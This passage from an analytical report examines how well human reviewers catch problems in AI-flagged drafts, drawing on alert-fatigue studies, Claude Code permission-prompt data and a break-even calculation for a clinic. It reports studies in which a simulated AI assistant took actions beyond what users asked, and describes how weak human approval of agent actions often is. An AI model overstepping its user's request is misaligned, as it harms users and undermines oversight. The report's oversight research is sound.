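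These results apply only partly to flagged text, because the doctors had a single piece of advice to accept or reject. A reviewer of flagged text sees a fluent draft that seems fine and a flag indicating that it isn't. She'll release bad texts if she trusts the draft and reject good ones if she trusts the flag. Which one she trusts probably depends on her experience with the guardrail. When 50 of 59 flags are mistakes, a receptionist will learn within days that the flag is usually wrong.

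### Approving out of habit

People asked to approve AI agents' actions almost always do. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, accepted 93% of its permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, only 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully.

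Anthropic also tested this directly by replacing one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' coding sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. In its earlier article, Anthropic acknowledged that the check missed 17% of a small set of real overreaching actions and was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The comparison therefore shows how poorly people review when prompts keep interrupting them, but it is weaker evidence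 of how well an attentive person can review.

A clinic's reviewers may well do better than the testers. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People expect to read a plan, whereas a permission prompt for a single command interrupts other work. A draft email is written in ordinary language and reading it is the reviewer's job, so reviewing one is probably more like reviewing a plan.

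Ordinary language doesn't solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. Only 21% of these participants approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 88% approved a phone call to the airport, perhaps because it seemed helpful.

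A second group in Yan's study was in a similar position to reviewers with a queue of flagged texts. An automatic check had cleared 8 of the 18 actions and passed them the other 10, including all 7 that overreached. So 70% of the actions they saw were bad, compared with 39% for the group that saw all 18. They still blocked only 53.9% of them. The prompts described each action in the same words for both groups. Reviewers who aren't told why a case was flagged have no reason to be stricter with it, which is a good argument for showing them the rule that flagged it.

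The remaining participants wrote their own rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. Like an "ask" rule, a require-approval verdict only moves the decision to a person, and that person's confidence isn't evidence that the approval step is working.

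### What clinical alerts show about false alarms

Hospitals have decades of experience with warnings that staff can dismiss. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors override 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. At one large medical centre, each admission triggered an average of 48 alerts, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that after enough false alarms, overriding can become a habit and clinicians may overlook alerts that could prevent harm.

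Clinicians seem to override more specific alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, about 4% for those who hadn't. That looks like judgement, since having already tolerated a drug is some evidence against the warning. Override rates also varied by specialty, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

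Overriding an alert resembles releasing a flagged text, because someone lets through what the software has questioned. But an override isn't necessarily a mistake, and doctors are defending their own prescriptions rather than a machine's draft, so these rates can't predict how many bad texts a receptionist would release. They suggest that a rule that mostly flags acceptable texts will make her worse at recognising the bad ones, and that making the rule more specific may help more than urging her to be careful.

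### Do highlights and second opinions help?

Marking the relevant passage saves reviewers time. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each checked ten AI answers to arithmetic or reading questions, and highlighting the supporting facts made them faster. Earlier research cited in the paper found that good highlights reduce effort in sorting tasks but poor ones make people less accurate. The clinic can safely mark a phone number that a pattern matched, but it should be more cautious about marking a passage that a language-model judge picked out.

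It is less clear whether the page should also offer an opinion on the text. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked paid raters to judge whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Separate groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. The main comparison covered 280 hard sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for those who saw only the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence. No other form of help produced a reliable gain.

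The reason was over-reliance on the fact-checker. When raters saw its reasoning and verdict along with the evidence, they reached 84% to 86% accuracy on sentences it had judged correctly, but did worse than unaided raters on those it had got wrong. Evidence alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the version with the verdict and a confidence score made them less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found something similar on 122 hard questions. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, with no reliable gain where it was wrong.

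*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a contrary result. In this trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating was an average from three models of different families, so it could contradict the recommendation, whereas the verdict in the DeepMind experiments came from the same system as everything else on the screen. That may explain the different results, although the tasks and the raters also differed.

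It is safer for the clinic to show the receptionist evidence than a label such as "probably a false positive". If the page puts the directory entry beside the phone number, the receptionist can see in a second that they match. The label would be right 85% of the time, but it would do the most harm on the 9 drafts a week that disclose a patient's details.

### Do required reasons help?

Many systems ask people to give a reason when they dismiss a warning. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It fired 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it in 59.6% of cases, choosing a reason from a list. In about seven out of eight overrides, the reason was a promise to measure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. The study had no comparison group without the list, so it can't show whether having to give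 a reason changed any doctor's decision.

Reviewers can easily select a promise as their reason, but promises are hard to check. A reason that states a fact, such as "this number is on our website", would be more useful to the clinic because the software could look for the number there and flag the reason if it's missing.

### Planted test drafts

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a baggage-screening experiment in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Planting known cases among the real ones is meant to make targets seem less rare, but in the breast-screening study it did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

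Feedback on known cases has had mixed results:

- Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Abnormal cells made up 20% of the real stream throughout. Labellers missed fewer of them when the known cases used for feedback were balanced between normal and abnormal.
- *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a mammography task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people so ready to report a target that it reversed the usual pattern.
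- *When experience does not promote expertise*, on how security professionals check identity documents, does not support feedback as a remedy. When the mix of genuine and fake documents was unbalanced, feedback shifted people's threshold.

These findings are compatible if reviewers learn from feedback how common bad cases are. A balanced set of test cases makes them more alert, while ordinary feedback on mostly good cases confirms that they can relax. The clinic's queue, with 15% bad drafts, is much closer to the 20% in the labelling experiment than to the 1% in the baggage task, so the rarity of bad cases should affect its reviewers less than it affects baggage screeners.

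Planted drafts are useful in any case for measuring how well reviewers judge, because the clinic knows the right answer to each. It needs a fair number of them to estimate the miss rate precisely. If staff release 4 of 20 planted disclosures, the estimated miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. The drafts should use invented patients, and the software must not send a planted draft when someone presses "send".

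### Limits on workload

Most of the evidence for limiting each reviewer's workload is indirect. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, although people in long sessions may have differed in other ways from those in short ones. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system, redesigned it with more selective criteria and cut alerts by 75%. Doctors accepted the redesigned system better. However, Yan's participants with 10 prompts did no better than those with 18, but 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

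The clinic's 59 drafts a week come to about 12 per working day, which is manageable if they don't all arrive together. An operator with hundreds of drafts a day should first try to narrow the rule, then split the queue among several people and limit how many each handles in one sitting.

Large platforms also rank their queues. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that automated detectors flagged too many harmless tweets to be used without human review, even at their highest scores, but ranked tweets well enough for moderators to see the likeliest violations first. Those tweets are already public, so more people see the violations the longer review takes. A disclosure in a held draft harms no one while the draft waits, so the clinic has little reason to review the worst drafts first and should start with the patients who need an answer soonest.

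### When is review worth it?

Suppose an operator's model writes 10,000 texts, 100 of which break a rule. The guardrail catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The review queue then holds 288 texts, 31% of them bad. If nobody reviews the queue, the operator delivers 10 bad texts and withholds 198 good ones. If reviewers release 90% of the good texts in the queue and 20% of the bad ones, they recover 178 good texts but also release 18 bad ones, which raises the number of bad texts delivered from 10 to 28. Review can't reduce that number below 10, because reviewers never see the bad texts that the guardrail missed.

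The result depends heavily on the reviewers:

| Reviewers | Good texts released | Bad texts released | Good texts recovered | Bad texts delivered in all | Good texts recovered per bad text let out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 10% | 188 | 19 | 21 |
| As in the example | 90% | 20% | 178 | 28 | 9.9 |
| Miss as many errors as the primary-care doctors | 90% | 67% | 178 | 70 | 3.0 |
| Miss as many as Anthropic's testers | 97% | 86% | 192 | 88 | 2.5 |
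| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 198 | 100 | 2.2 |

The doctors and testers judged other material, and the shares of good texts in those two rows are guesses, so the rows only illustrate how poor review can be.

The last column gives the break-even point. Review is worthwhile, leaving aside staff time, if a bad text does less harm than that many recovered good texts do good. In general, the figure is

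((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (*g* ÷ *b*)

where *p* is the share of the queue that is bad, *g* is the share of good texts that reviewers release, and *b* is the share of bad texts that they release. Reviewers who can't distinguish good from bad release both at the same rate, so *g* ÷ *b* is 1 and the figure is 2.2 however strict they are. The operator would get the same ratio by releasing flagged texts at random.

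In this formula, halving *b* from 20% to 10% doubles the break-even figure, whereas raising *g* from 90% to 100% increases it by only a ninth. Reviewers should therefore reject drafts they are unsure about when bad texts could do serious harm.

Staff time can be included by comparing review with having staff write all 288 replies by hand. At five minutes each, that takes 24 hours. If a review takes one minute, the example's reviewers spend 4.8 hours reading the queue and then write the 92 replies whose drafts don't go out, for a total of about 12.5 hours. Review saves 11.5 hours but lets out 18 bad texts, which is about 38 minutes saved per bad text. Replies written by hand can contain breaches too, so the real difference in safety is somewhat smaller. Few clinics would disclose a patient's details to save 38 minutes, but if the rule only forbids an informal greeting, the saving is easily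 worth it.

The mix of harmful and harmless texts in the queue matters as much as the reviewers. In the clinic's invented week, 50 of 59 flagged drafts are harmless, and the same reviewers would recover 25 good drafts for each disclosure they let out. Real queues can have a much higher share of harmful texts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people judged posts from the social network Bluesky and considered 2.7% of random posts unsafe, but 83.7% of those that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled. That service combines software with human moderators, so a purely automatic guardrail might be less precise. If a queue of 288 texts had the same mix as the labelled posts, about 241 would be bad and 47 good, and the example's reviewers would recover 42 good texts while letting out 48 bad ones.

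So review becomes less worthwhile as a guardrail gets more precise, because the reviewer has fewer good texts to rescue and more bad ones to release by mistake. The operator should do the calculation separately for each rule, using planted drafts to estimate *b* and carefully rereading past flags to estimate *p*. For access keys, the calculation supports a final denial. For phone numbers, exempting those on the clinic's own website would leave 29 flagged drafts in the invented week, but 31% of them would be bad, and the break-even figure would fall from 25 to 10.
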